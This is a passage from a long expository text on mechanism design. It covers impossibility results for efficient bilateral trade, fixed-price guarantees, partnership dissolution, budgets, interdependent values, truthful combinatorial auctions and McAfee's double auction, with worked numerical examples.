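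*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives the main idea for mechanisms that don't use chance. For a given report by Ann, the price Ben receives can't depend on his own report, or he would choose the report that brought the higher price. Likewise, for a given report by Ben, the price Ann pays can't depend on hers. Any two trades must therefore have the same price. If the mechanism trades for two pairs of values, it must also trade for the lower of the two sellers' values and the higher of the two buyers' values. Either that trade shares a seller's value or a buyer's value with each of the others, or a further trade links them in the same way, so all the prices are equal. A mechanism that uses chance can only draw the fixed price at random. This gives no better guarantee, because the best price in the draw does at least as well as the average.

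In Myerson's example, the best fixed prices are $20 and $80. Each gives an average gain of $30, compared with $33.33 under his Bayesian plan.

Fixed prices do reasonably well when buyers tend to value the object more than sellers. McAfee proved that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gain. Ben accepts such a price at least half the time, and whenever he does, Ann gains any amount by which her value exceeds the price. Ann also accepts at least half the time, and whenever she does, Ben gains any amount by which the price exceeds his value.

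Without this condition, the share can be close to zero. Suppose both values lie between $0 and $10, the chance that Ann's is above t is e^(−t), and the chance that Ben's is below t is e^(t − 10). Then, for every price, the chance that Ben's value is below it and Ann's is above it is e^(−10), so the first-best gain averages 10e^(−10) dollars. At any fixed price, Ann and Ben each expect to gain less than e^(−10) dollars, so together they get less than 20% of the first-best gain. In a similar example with values up to $100, they get less than 2%. When trade is worthwhile, the two values are usually close together but can be anywhere in the range, so a fixed price usually doesn't fall between them.

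*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this guarantee falls as the possible gain shrinks relative to the object's average value to the seller. The last column follows from the other two.

| First-best gain, as a multiple of the seller's average value | Share of the gain that the best fixed price guarantees | Share of welfare |
|---|---|---|
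| about 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 99% |

The first row is the worst case for welfare. Lin and colleagues, and independently Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai, proved that the best fixed price always achieves at least 73.8% of the highest possible welfare and that no higher figure holds for all distributions. In the distributions closest to this bound, the buyer almost always has an ordinary value but has a tiny chance of an enormous one, and the seller's values spread over the ordinary range. A low price excludes sellers with higher values, even when the buyer's value is enormous. A high price lets every seller trade with the rare high-value buyer, but ordinary buyers won't pay it.

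Requiring strategyproofness for only one side improves this guarantee slightly. Dobzinski and Shaulker let the buyer make an offer, subject to a minimum price that depends on the distributions of their values. The seller does best to accept any offer above his value, whatever he believes about the buyer. With the right minimum, the mechanism achieves at least 74.6% of the highest possible welfare.

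### Burning money

A mechanism could also charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. This is unnecessary in a Bayesian mechanism, which could return the expected difference as a fixed payment without affecting anyone's incentives.

Burning money also doesn't help a strategyproof mechanism that doesn't use randomness. Suppose such a mechanism traded when Ben's value was $0 and Ann's was $1, and also when Ben's was $2 and Ann's was $3. It would then have to trade when Ben's was $0 and Ann's was $3. Ann could report $1 there, so she would pay at most $1, and Ben could report $2, so he would have to receive at least $2. The mechanism would be at least $1 short, and burning money can't cover a shortage.

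A mechanism that uses chance can avoid the deficit by trading in the first two cases with a probability below 1, but it must then burn money for some values in between. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, found distributions for which such a mechanism gives both the buyer and the seller a larger expected gain than any fixed price does, by an arbitrarily large factor. But they also proved that for any fixed share of the first-best gain, however small, there are independent distributions for which every strategyproof mechanism without outside money achieves less than that share, even if the burnt money counts as part of the gain.

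## When can private owners trade efficiently after all?

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that one person owns the whole object, that the buyer's and seller's values are independent and can lie anywhere in overlapping intervals, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone however much money they have. If any one of these assumptions fails, efficient trade may be possible without a subsidy.

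### Shared ownership

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit the piano together. The efficient outcome is for whoever values it more to buy out the other. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied this problem for any number of partners whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In their model, a partner's value for a share of the asset is proportional to the size of the share.

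A sole owner can only sell, so he has reason to overstate his value, and someone who owns nothing can only buy, so she has reason to understate hers. A part-owner may buy or sell. Suppose Ann is a part-owner. If her value is low, she will probably sell and would like to overstate it. If it is high, she will probably buy and would like to understate it. The two motives cancel out at the value in between for which she expects to end up, on average, with the share she started with. The mechanism doesn't have to reward her for honesty at that value, so it is where she gains least from taking part.

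Let Ann own a share r of the piano and Ben the rest, with each person's value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under efficient trade, Ann gets the piano with probability v if her value is v. As her value rises, her expected utility from honesty therefore rises at a rate of v, while the value of her share rises at a rate of r. Her gain from taking part is lowest at v = r, and at any other value it is higher by (v − r)²/2. Averaged over all her values, this excess is (r³ + (1 − r)³)/6. Ben's is the same, so together they must expect to gain at least r² − r + 1/3.

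The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the piano is worth 1/2 on average without trade, so efficient trade creates an expected gain of 1/6. Efficient trade is possible exactly when this gain covers the total that the two owners must expect to gain in order to take part and report their values truthfully. If one owner's share is r, this condition is r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3, so the larger share can be at most about 79%.

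| Larger share | What the two must expect | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| 79% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 90% | 0.243 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The last row is the ordinary sale, with its shortfall of 1/6. For n partners with shares r₁, ..., rₙ and the same uniform values, the condition is

r₁^(n/(n−1)) + ... + rₙ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1).

The largest possible share is 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

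Cramton and colleagues proved that, for every distribution in their model, equal shares allow efficient trade and sole ownership does not. A simple auction shows why equal shares work. With n partners, the highest bidder takes the asset and pays each of the others 1/n of a price between the two highest bids. Someone who bids their true value can't end up worse off by taking part. If they win, they buy the other shares for no more than those shares are worth to them, and if they lose, they sell their own share for at least what it is worth to them. A different bid may earn them more, but in equilibrium partners with higher values bid higher, so the asset goes to the partner who values it most.

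When two equal partners have values between $0 and $100 and the price is halfway between their bids, each bids two thirds of their value plus $16.67. A partner who values the piano at $20 overstates and bids $30, one who values it at $80 understates and bids $70, and one who values it at $50 bids honestly.

This auction ignores how much each partner owns, so large owners may refuse to join. With uniform values, it works for two partners only if neither owns more than 57.7%. Cramton and colleagues therefore designed a bidding game that succeeds whenever any mechanism can. Fixed payments first compensate the larger owners. The highest bidder then gets the asset, and every partner, including the losers, pays their own bid, which the others share equally.

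Suppose Ben owns 70% of the piano and Ann 30%. Ann first pays Ben $10. Each partner then pays the other their bid, win or lose, and the equilibrium bid is the square of the bidder's value divided by 200. If the piano is worth $90 to Ann and $60 to Ben, she bids $40.50 and he bids $18. Ann gets the piano, and Ben receives a net $32.50 for a share worth $42 to him. He still had reason to take part, because his expected gain before the bidding was $44.67. The fixed payments depend on the distribution of values, so whoever sets them must know it. The game works best for risk-neutral bidders, and partners who collude can avoid paying losing bids.

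Many two-person partnerships instead have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. This is not efficient. With equal shares and values between $0 and $100, a partner who values the whole business at $90 does best to name a price of $70 for it, so the other partner will buy even if they value it at only $80. The loss is only about 6% of the gain from trade.

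Cramton and colleagues took up the subject because the US Federal Communications Commission planned to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a sole owner, and no resale procedure can then guarantee that the licence goes to the applicant who values it most. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owns 1/n of the licence. They would do better to form a partnership, which would be certain to win, and use the bidding game to decide who gets the licence.

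### Two assets

The advantage of dispersed ownership doesn't always carry over to several assets. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) considers two people and two different assets. Each person has a private value for each asset alone and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separately, and substitutes if it is worth less.

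| | One person owns both | Each owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Never efficient | Efficient for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Efficient for some distributions | Never efficient |

Suppose Ann and Ben own adjoining plots. Each plot alone is worth at most $20,000 to its owner, but the pair is worth at least $50,000 to either of them. A second-price auction of the pair then raises at least $50,000, which is enough to pay each owner $20,000, the most their own plot could be worth to them. Efficient trade therefore needs no outside money. If the plots are substitutes, each person may be reluctant to sell their own plot and would get less out of a second one, and the gains from trade never cover what both must receive.

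The other favourable case, a single owner of two substitutes, requires that the owner may be worse off with both assets than with one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees. Figueroa and Skreta note that the result fails if people can discard an unwanted asset at no cost. If the two assets are identical, the older pattern returns, and efficient trade is never possible with a single owner but is sometimes possible when each person owns one, whether the assets are complements or substitutes.

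### Gaps between possible values

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with seller values of $1 or $4 and buyer values of $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 is efficient because nobody's value is near it. Adding a small density over the intervals from $1 to $4 and from $0 to $3 rules out full efficiency, but the loss can be small. If each side's value had a 1% chance of being drawn uniformly from its interval, the $2 price would still capture about 99.7% of the gains from trade.

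Gaps between the possible values don't guarantee efficient trade. In Myerson's bargaining example, the seller values the item at $0 (eager) or $80 (reluctant), and the buyer values it at $100 (eager) or $20 (reluctant). Suppose they trade at $50 if both are eager, and at the reluctant side's value if only one is eager. If each side is eager with probability p, an eager seller expects to gain 50p + 20(1 − p) dollars by being honest and 80p by posing as reluctant. An eager buyer faces the same choice. Honesty is therefore optimal if p is at most 0.4, and trade is then fully efficient. Myerson set p at 0.5, so under this pricing rule an eager trader would do better by posing as reluctant.

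### Correlated values

The theorem also assumes that neither side can infer anything about the other's value from their own. When they can, a mechanism can use one side's report to check the other's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in 1988. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, report that McAfee and Philip Reny applied it to a buyer and a seller in 1992 and came as close to efficiency as desired, under a condition on hazard rates.

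Suppose Myerson's values and the prices stay the same, but each side is more likely to be eager when the other is. An eager trader puts the chance that the other side is eager at 0.6, and a reluctant trader puts it at 0.4. An eager seller now expects $38 from honesty and $48 from lying. Suppose the mechanism also makes every seller who reports $80 bet with an insurer. The seller wins $20 if the buyer is reluctant and pays $30 if the buyer is eager. The bet is fair for a seller who reports $80 honestly, since 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30. A liar expects to lose $10 on it, which cancels the $10 gain from lying. With a matching bet for buyers, trade is always efficient and the insurer breaks even on average.

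The bets must grow as the correlation weakens. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.49, the seller's bet would have to win him about $135 or lose him about $140, though the object is worth at most $100. The designer must also know the probabilities precisely. If a reluctant seller's chance of meeting an eager buyer were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the $20 and $30 bet would cost him $2.50 on average, and he would refuse to take part. If the mechanism cannot rely on a prior, risk-neutral traders are again limited to fixed prices, as Čopič and Ponsatí (2015) also proved in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*.

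### When wealth changes what the object is worth

With quasi-linear utility, the only gain from trade comes from giving the object to the person who values it more. Garratt and Pycia assume instead that people will pay more for the object the richer they are. Money and the object can then be worth more together than apart, so even two people with identical preferences may gain from a lottery.

In their simplest example, owning the object multiplies the utility of money by 1 + θ, where θ is private. Suppose Ben has the piano and $1,000, and Ann has $3,000. A lottery gives the piano and all $4,000 to Ben with probability 1/4 and to Ann with probability 3/4. Ben's expected utility stays the same, and Ann's is multiplied by 1 + her θ. The lottery doesn't require anyone to report θ, so nobody can lie about it. It is also efficient, because any division that separates the piano from some of the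 money is worse for both people than a lottery for everything at some odds. The example is special because both people are willing to stake everything they own.

In general, the mechanism randomly chooses whether the seller keeps the object or the buyer gets it, and each outcome has its own division of the money. Reports affect both the odds and the division. Garratt and Pycia illustrate this with utility equal to θ plus the logarithm of the person's money, where θ now counts only for whoever has the object and lies between 2 and 100. An honest seller whose θ is 51 keeps the object with probability 0.505. Reporting 2 would bring the seller more money but cut that probability to 0.433, and Garratt and Pycia calculate that the seller's expected utility would fall from 24.87 to 22.01.

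Their main theorem says that, for all but one division of the starting money, efficient trade is possible if people's utilities depend little enough on their private information. The lottery produces a gain even when everyone's preferences are known. As people's possible preferences become more alike, the amount they must receive to be honest shrinks until the lottery's gain covers it.

How much this matters depends on the object's price relative to people's wealth. The logarithmic example is unrealistic because the seller starts with less than one part in 10²² of the money. Suppose instead that the seller has $100,000, the buyer has $110,000, and both are just indifferent to trading at $10,000. By the same formula, choosing the owner by coin toss and dividing the money equally is worth about $120 to each of them. For a $200 piano, the gain would be about five cents each, which would offset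 hardly any private information. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia argue that efficient trade is possible when risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough, and they support this with specifications based on empirical estimates.

These results depend on honesty being best on average. Garratt and Pycia found that when efficiency requires a lottery with money on both sides, generally no efficient mechanism keeps honesty best once each side knows the other's preferences. Čopič and Ponsatí, in *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders*, found that prior-free mechanisms approach full efficiency only as risk aversion grows without limit.

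### What this means for the Coase theorem

The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, an asset ends up with whoever values it most, no matter who owned it first. Private information is a cost of bargaining that clear property rights don't remove. William Samuelson drew this conclusion in 1985, and Cramton and colleagues showed exactly which divisions of ownership allow an efficient result.

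*Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) explains that when some partners tend to value the asset more than others, efficient trade is easiest to finance if those partners own larger shares, although those who tend to value it least should still own something. Karsten Fieseler and colleagues showed in 2003 that if one partner's information affects what the asset is worth to the others, there may be no division of ownership that allows efficient trade.

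The initial division of property can persist for a long time. Loertscher and Wasser cite a study by Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie of land that the state of Georgia gave away by lottery. Original parcel size predicted farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect took 150 years to disappear. Private information may be part of the reason, but legal fees and the difficulty of assembling neighbouring plots would have had a similar effect.

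## When do payments fail to produce the greatest welfare?

The VCG mechanism yields the greatest welfare only if a dollar adds the same utility for everyone, at every level of wealth. Participants must also know what each option is worth to them, and someone must be able to work out which option has the highest total value.

### Rich and poor bidders

Suppose a heater is worth $100 to Ann, who is rich, and $60 to Ben, who is poor. An extra dollar adds 1 unit of well-being for Ann and 3 for Ben, so the heater would add 100 units for her and 180 for him. Under VCG, Ann gets the heater and pays $60. Whether this produces less total well-being than giving the heater to Ben depends on where the $60 goes.

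| | Ann | Ben | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann buys the heater and Ben receives the $60 | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Ben gets the heater free | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Ann buys the heater and they share the $60 | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Ann buys the heater and the $60 leaves the group | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the designer can direct cash to Ben, selling to the highest bidder is still best, because Ben is as happy with $60 as with the heater. If the designer can't, giving Ben the heater may do more good than selling it.

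A designer who knows how much a dollar means to each person can add welfare weights to VCG, which Roberts' theorem allows. If Ben's weight is three times Ann's, he wins and pays $33.33, a third of Ann's loss. But the designer can't learn the weights by asking, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by three changes none of his choices. Nothing he does under any mechanism can reveal whether he is poor or just not very keen. The designer can only use what willingness to pay suggests about need.

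Suppose a city has 60 heaters for 100 people, whose willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. An extra dollar adds 3 units of well-being for people who would pay less than $50 and 1 unit for the rest. The table compares four ways to distribute the heaters. In the last column, the city returns its revenue to all 100 people equally, so each dollar of revenue adds 2 units of well-being on average.

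| Rule | Well-being from heaters, after payment | Revenue | Total if a dollar of revenue is worth 1 | Total if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at $40, the market price | 1,900 | $2,400 | 4,300 | 6,700 |
| Cap the price at $20 and draw lots among the 80 who want to buy | 3,075 | $1,200 | 4,275 | 5,475 |
| Give the heaters away by lottery | 4,500 | $0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Offer a choice: a heater for $40 or a free lottery ticket with a 43% chance | 3,500 | $1,172 | 4,672 | 5,843 |

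When a dollar of revenue is worth 1, the last rule is best. People who would pay more than about $71 buy a heater, and everyone else takes a ticket. The price cap does slightly worse than the market because it gives nothing to the 20 people who would pay least.

Whether rationing helps depends on the weights. Write λ(t) for the welfare weight of people willing to pay t, and α for the value of a dollar of revenue. Giving people at t a better chance of a heater brings in t dollars, but everyone above t must then pay less, since they could pretend to be at t. With an even spread from 0 to 100, the benefit per unit of probability is

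αt + ∫ (λ(r) − α) dr,

taken from t to 100. Its slope is 2α − λ(t). As long as λ(t) is below 2α, the designer should favour people who would pay more, and a price does this. Where λ(t) is above 2α, the designer would rather favour those who would pay less, and the best honest rule is a lottery with equal chances, as it can be when payments are pure waste. In the example, the poorer half has a weight of 3, which is above 2α if revenue is worth 1 and below it if revenue is worth 2.

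Research on this question goes back to 1977, when Martin Weitzman observed that departing from market allocation can help with redistribution. Daniele Condorelli studied it as a mechanism design problem in 2013. According to *Market Equilibria With Buying Rights* (2025), he found that markets are optimal when willingness to pay matches the designer's priorities, and non-market rules are optimal otherwise. In 2021 Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour extended the analysis to markets with buyers and sellers. If one side is poorer, the best mechanism taxes trade and pays the proceeds to that side. If inequality within a side is large enough, and market behaviour reveals it, price controls with rationing can be best.

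*Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) studies programmes whose participants can also buy in a private market, which limits what the programme can charge them. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) considers a seller who cares about buyers' welfare. If the seller gives more weight to people with low values and less to people with high values, keeping the average weight the same, the best price rises. This is because a price cut helps only those who buy, and people with low values mostly don't.

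### Budgets

Ann and Ben want two identical bicycles. Each bicycle is worth $10 to Ann, who has $11, and $9 to Ben, who has $8. Giving both bicycles to Ann produces the highest total value, $20. VCG would then charge her $18, the value Ben loses, but she has only $11.

The clinching auction, which Lawrence Ausubel invented and Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan adapted to budgets, avoids this problem. The price rises from zero, and each bidder demands as many bicycles as they want and can afford. When the other bidders demand fewer bicycles than are for sale, a bidder buys the leftover ones at the current price. Above $4, Ben can afford only one bicycle, so Ann buys one for $4. She has $7 left and can't bid above that, so Ben buys the other for $7. The total value is $19. The result is still Pareto-efficient, since Ann can't afford the $9 Ben would want for his bicycle.

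Nobody can gain by lying about their values, but Ben can gain by lying about his budget. If he claims to have $12, Ann is the first to run short, at $5.50. Ben gets a bicycle at that price, and Ann gets the other for $6.50. Ben saves $1.50 and never has to show the money he claimed to have.

Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved that no auction can solve this problem without using chance. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) explains that when budgets are public, the clinching auction is the only strategyproof auction that is always Pareto-efficient, and that no such auction exists when budgets are private. Both results assume that nobody loses by taking part and that the auction never pays bidders. An auction that uses chance can avoid the impossibility. Instead of charging Ben $5.50, it can charge him either his whole reported budget or nothing, with odds that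 make $5.50 the average, so someone who claims to have $12 may have to pay $12. Understating a budget doesn't help either, at least when the good is divisible.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) proves that even if the auctioneer knows every bidder's budget, no strategyproof auction is always Pareto-efficient when the auctioneer doesn't know which items each bidder wants.

Maximizing total value is even harder. Suppose n people each have $1, and an object is worth $1 million to one of them and $2 to the others. The auction can't charge anyone more than $1, so everybody would claim the higher value, and the auction can do little better than draw a name at random. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) therefore proposes measuring liquid welfare instead, which counts each person's value only up to their budget. Giving Ann and Ben a bicycle each then counts as $10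 + $8 = $18, while giving Ann both counts as only $11. Some truthful auctions always achieve at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare.

### Wealth effects

A budget is an extreme case of utility that isn't linear in money. The dictatorship theorem of Ma and colleagues covers milder cases, in which people's preferences are not parallel because what they already pay affects how much extra they would pay for a better option. It applies to decisions among three or more options if the domain meets two conditions:

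- Each participant may have parallel preferences with any willingness to pay for each option. All quasi-linear preferences together meet this condition.
- At least n − 1 of the n participants may also have at least one non-parallel preference.

The number n − 1 is exact. If two people's preferences were certain to be parallel, a VCG mechanism could count only their reports and be strategyproof without being a dictatorship.

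Ann's prices must depend on how strongly Ben prefers the park to the library. If Ben's preferences are not parallel, the strength of his preference depends on what he pays, which depends on Ann's report. But Ann's prices can't depend on her own report.

Ma and colleagues also prove a similar theorem, on a slightly richer domain, for mechanisms that may pay participants or leave them worse off for taking part. Suppose each dollar paid reduces a participant's utility by one of two amounts, depending on the option chosen. A dollar might matter slightly more to Ben if the town builds a pool, because he would spend money on swimming. If any combination of the two amounts is possible, every strategyproof mechanism that doesn't use chance and can choose any option is a dictatorship with fixed prices, however close the two amounts are.

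That result rules out exact strategyproofness, but VCG may still be nearly strategyproof. If the two amounts differ by 1%, nobody can gain more than about 1% of the payments involved by lying. The theorem also doesn't apply to some problems. With only two options, all preferences are parallel. And when each person wants at most one item, selling the items at the lowest prices that balance supply and demand is truthful whatever the shape of people's utility for money.

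### When one person knows what an option is worth to another

*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) gives an example in which two companies compete for the right to drill on a piece of land. Only company 1 has tested the land and knows that it holds s units of oil. Because the companies' costs differ, company 1 would earn a profit of 2s − 1 and company 2 a profit of 3s − 2, in millions of dollars. Company 1 should therefore drill if s is between 0.5 and 1, and company 2 if s is above 1.

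No payments can make company 1 reveal s. Drilling would earn it $0.6 million if s is 0.8 and $1.4 million if s is 1.2. To make it give up the land when s is 1.2, the mechanism must offer at least $1.4 million more for not drilling than for drilling. But company 1 would then also give up the land when s is 0.8.

If company 2 had done the test instead, a price of $1 million would work. That is the profit each company would make at s = 1, where the best choice changes. Company 2 would pay it when s is above 1 but not when s is below 1. Dasgupta and Maskin's general condition is that whenever two bidders tie for the highest value, a change in one bidder's information affects that bidder's own value more than the other's. If this holds and each bidder's information is a single number, an efficient auction exists.

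A second-price auction may not give the item to the bidder who values it most, because a third bidder's information can determine which of the other two should win, and those two can't take it into account in their bids. In Dasgupta and Maskin's auction, each bidder submits a bid that depends on the others' values. The auctioneer finds values consistent with all the bids, and the winner pays the lowest value at which they would still have won. The auctioneer doesn't have to know how one bidder's information affects another's value.

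A bidder then does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever information they have. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) points out that honesty can't be guaranteed to be best if others lie, because one bidder's false report can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another.

Efficiency is usually impossible when someone's information has several dimensions. Suppose Ann knows that the oil under a piece of land is worth y to anyone who drills there, and that she would save x by using equipment she owns nearby. The land is worth x + y to her and y + 5 to Ben, so she should get it only if x is above 5. But her willingness to pay depends only on x + y. She should win if x is 6 and y is 2, and lose if x is 2 and y is 6. The land is worth 8 to her in both cases, so she will respond to any payments in the same way.

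*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2000) shows that the problem remains even when Ann knows only one number about each option and each option can have its own price. Suppose the park is worth a to Ann and the library is worth b, and only she knows a and b. The park is also worth a to Ben, but the library is worth nothing to him, so the park produces more total welfare if 2a is greater than b.

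- If a = 2 and b = 5, the library is best. Ann prefers it by 3, so it can cost her at most 3 more than the park.
- If a = 6 and b = 10, the park is best. Ann prefers the library by 4, so it must cost her at least 4 more than the park.

Payments can change how much more Ann must value the library before she chooses it, but they can't make her count the park's value twice. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that an efficient mechanism exists only if each person trades off their pieces of information at the same rate as the whole group would. These rates match when values are private, but otherwise only by coincidence. The theorem rules out even Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms with unlimited subsidies and compulsory participation, though it assumes that people's information is independent.

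The limits are tighter if honesty must be best whatever information the others have. According to *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019), Jehiel and colleagues proved in 2006 that in typical problems with multidimensional information, the only rules that meet this requirement without using chance always choose the same option.

A designer who cannot achieve full efficiency can still aim for partial efficiency. In many cases, Dasgupta and Maskin's auction does as well as incentives allow. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) gives a truthful auction for one object that guarantees a share of the highest value proportional to 1/d, where d limits how much values depend on everyone's information. If we replaced one bidder's information at a time with the least favourable possible, leaving the others' unchanged, the resulting drops in any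 bidder's value would add up to at most d times that value.

### When the best option is too hard to find

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items. Thirty items form more than a billion bundles, so bidders can't always list a value for every bundle, and finding the best allocation may take too long even if they can. One shortcut is to find a good allocation with a fast algorithm and charge VCG payments based on it.

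Payments can make lying worthwhile when the algorithm that chooses the outcome doesn't always find the greatest welfare. Suppose two plots of land are worth $100,000 together to Ann, who has no use for just one. The first plot is worth $60,000 to Ben, and the second is worth $60,000 to Cat. A simple algorithm accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that is still possible, and so on. If everyone is honest, Ann gets both plots. She pays the $120,000 in value that Ben and Cat would have had without her, so she loses $20,000. She could have avoided the loss by bidding less than $60,000.

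Ben can do better by bidding $101,000. The algorithm then gives him the first plot and Cat the second. He pays $40,000, which is Ann's $100,000 minus Cat's $60,000, and gains $20,000. His lie also raises the true total value from $100,000 to $120,000. But Ben has no bid that is always best, because if the plots were worth $130,000 to Ann, outbidding her would cost him $70,000 for a plot worth $60,000 to him.

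Nisan and Ronen (2011) proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that almost every shortcut of this kind has the same flaw. They call an algorithm reasonable if an item that only one person wants always goes to that person. With VCG payments, no reasonable algorithm makes honesty best unless it always finds the best allocation. To keep the auction strategyproof, the designer can only limit the set of possible allocations and find the best one within that set. For example, an auction that sold the two plots only as a single lot would be strategyproof. But if Ben were the only person who wanted the first plot, and Cat would pay more for the second than Ben would for the first, Cat would get both.

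Nisan and Ronen also proposed a "second chance" mechanism. Under VCG payments, the only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better allocation, so the mechanism lets people suggest alternative inputs without lying. Ben reports his true value of $60,000 and asks for the algorithm to be run again as if he had bid $101,000. The mechanism compares the two results using the honest reports and chooses the better one. As far as Ben knows, he then can't gain by lying, because he can test any lie that he thinks might help. He might still have gained from a lie that he didn't think of.

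### What truthful combinatorial auctions can guarantee

Researchers usually measure an auction by how much smaller its total value can be than the best possible total. They require that the amount of information bidders exchange grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of items, m. The table shows the best known results, ignoring constant factors except where a number appears. A bidder's values are XOS if there is a set of price lists such that the value of each bundle equals the highest total any list gives it. This includes every case where an extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has.

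| Bidders' values | Best factor without incentives | Truthful, no chance | Truthful, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | √m | m/log m | √m |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | log log m |

Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* that the gaps between the guarantees of truthful and other auctions may exist because researchers have found too few good truthful auctions or too few impossibility proofs. They have proved only a few such gaps. With two XOS bidders, an auction that ignores incentives can guarantee 75% of the greatest possible welfare, but a truthful one can't guarantee more than about 74.6%.

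Ron and colleagues found a larger gap with three bidders. For two of them, no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, and the third wants one particular bundle. A truthful auction must offer the third bidder a price p that doesn't depend on their report. Suppose the other two could get a total value of c from all the items.

- If the bundle is worth slightly more than p to the third bidder, they buy it. The remaining items may then be worth almost nothing to the others, so the total is about p when c was possible.
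- If it is worth slightly less than p, they don't buy it. The auction may then get only c/2 from the other two, because finding a better allocation takes too much communication, when c + p was possible.

The best price makes these two shares equal, at 0.366. If bidders just followed instructions, the auction could guarantee half.

*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows that the exact honesty requirement matters when an auction asks questions over several rounds. Most of this research requires only that honesty be best when the others answer as if they had some possible set of values. Under a stricter requirement, honesty must be best for a bidder even if a rival's later answers depend arbitrarily on what she said earlier. Suppose bidders have gross-substitutes values, meaning that a rise in the price of some items never makes them want fewer of the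 others. VCG then finds the best allocation with little communication under the weaker requirement. Under the stricter one, every deterministic auction with little communication falls short by a factor of at least about m^(1/7), where m is the number of items.

The best randomized truthful auctions use posted prices. The auctioneer sets a price for each item, and buyers arrive one at a time and choose what they like from what is left. A buyer's report can't change the prices, so honesty is always best. For XOS buyers, the guaranteed factor improved from √m in 2005 to (log log m)² in 2021. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, October 2026) reduced it to log log m, using an auction that serves buyers in random order and sometimes offers all the items together at one price instead. It is still unknown whether a truthful auction can achieve a constant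 factor.

The auctioneer can achieve a constant fraction of the greatest welfare, on average, if they know the distribution of buyers' values. For a single item, let M be the average highest value among the buyers, and offer the item to each arriving buyer at a price of M/2 until it sells. If the item sells with probability q, the seller receives qM/2 on average. Every buyer who arrives while the item is unsold gains any excess of their value over the price, and the item remains unsold throughout with probability 1 − q. The buyers' gains are therefore at least (1 − q)(M − M/2) on average. Together, the seller and the buyers get at least M/2 on average, half of the best possible average.

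Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier proved that item prices can also guarantee half of the greatest welfare for XOS buyers of many items. Their prices depend on averages, which rare high values can distort. Rubinstein and Singla instead look for prices at which each item sells about half the time. Their method comes as close to the one-half guarantee as desired, and the number of past examples it needs of each buyer's values grows only as log log m, where m is the number of items.

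## Does the conflict shrink as the number of participants grows?

Whether the conflict shrinks depends on what the group is deciding. With more participants, each person's report has less effect on the outcome. A trader in a large market can hardly move the price, so they gain little by lying about how much they value a good. But when a group relies on voluntary payments for something everyone shares, a person whose report won't change the decision has no reason to admit a high value.

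### Markets with many buyers and sellers

When one buyer meets one seller, nobody else's report is available to set the price. In a larger market, a mechanism can set the price using the reports of people who don't trade. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents a strategyproof mechanism that does this.

| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $10 |
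| 2 | $70 | $30 |
| 3 | $50 | $45 |
| 4 | $40 | $80 |

The greatest possible gain is $80 + $40 + $5 = $125, when the first three pairs trade. McAfee's rule first tries a price of $60, the midpoint of the values of the fourth pair, who shouldn't trade. If the third buyer and seller would both accept that price, all three pairs trade at it. Here the third buyer wouldn't pay $60, so the rule cancels the third trade and uses that pair's values as prices. The first two buyers pay $50 each and the first two sellers receive $45 each. The gain is $120, or 96% of the maximum, and the auctioneer keeps $10 of it.

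The people who trade can't improve their own prices, and the people left out would lose money by lying to get in. If the third buyer bid more than $60, all three pairs would trade at $60, but the bicycle is worth only $50 to her. If the third seller asked for less than $30, he would sell at a loss for $30. VCG would let all three pairs trade, but it would charge each buyer $45 and pay each seller $50, leaving a deficit of $15.

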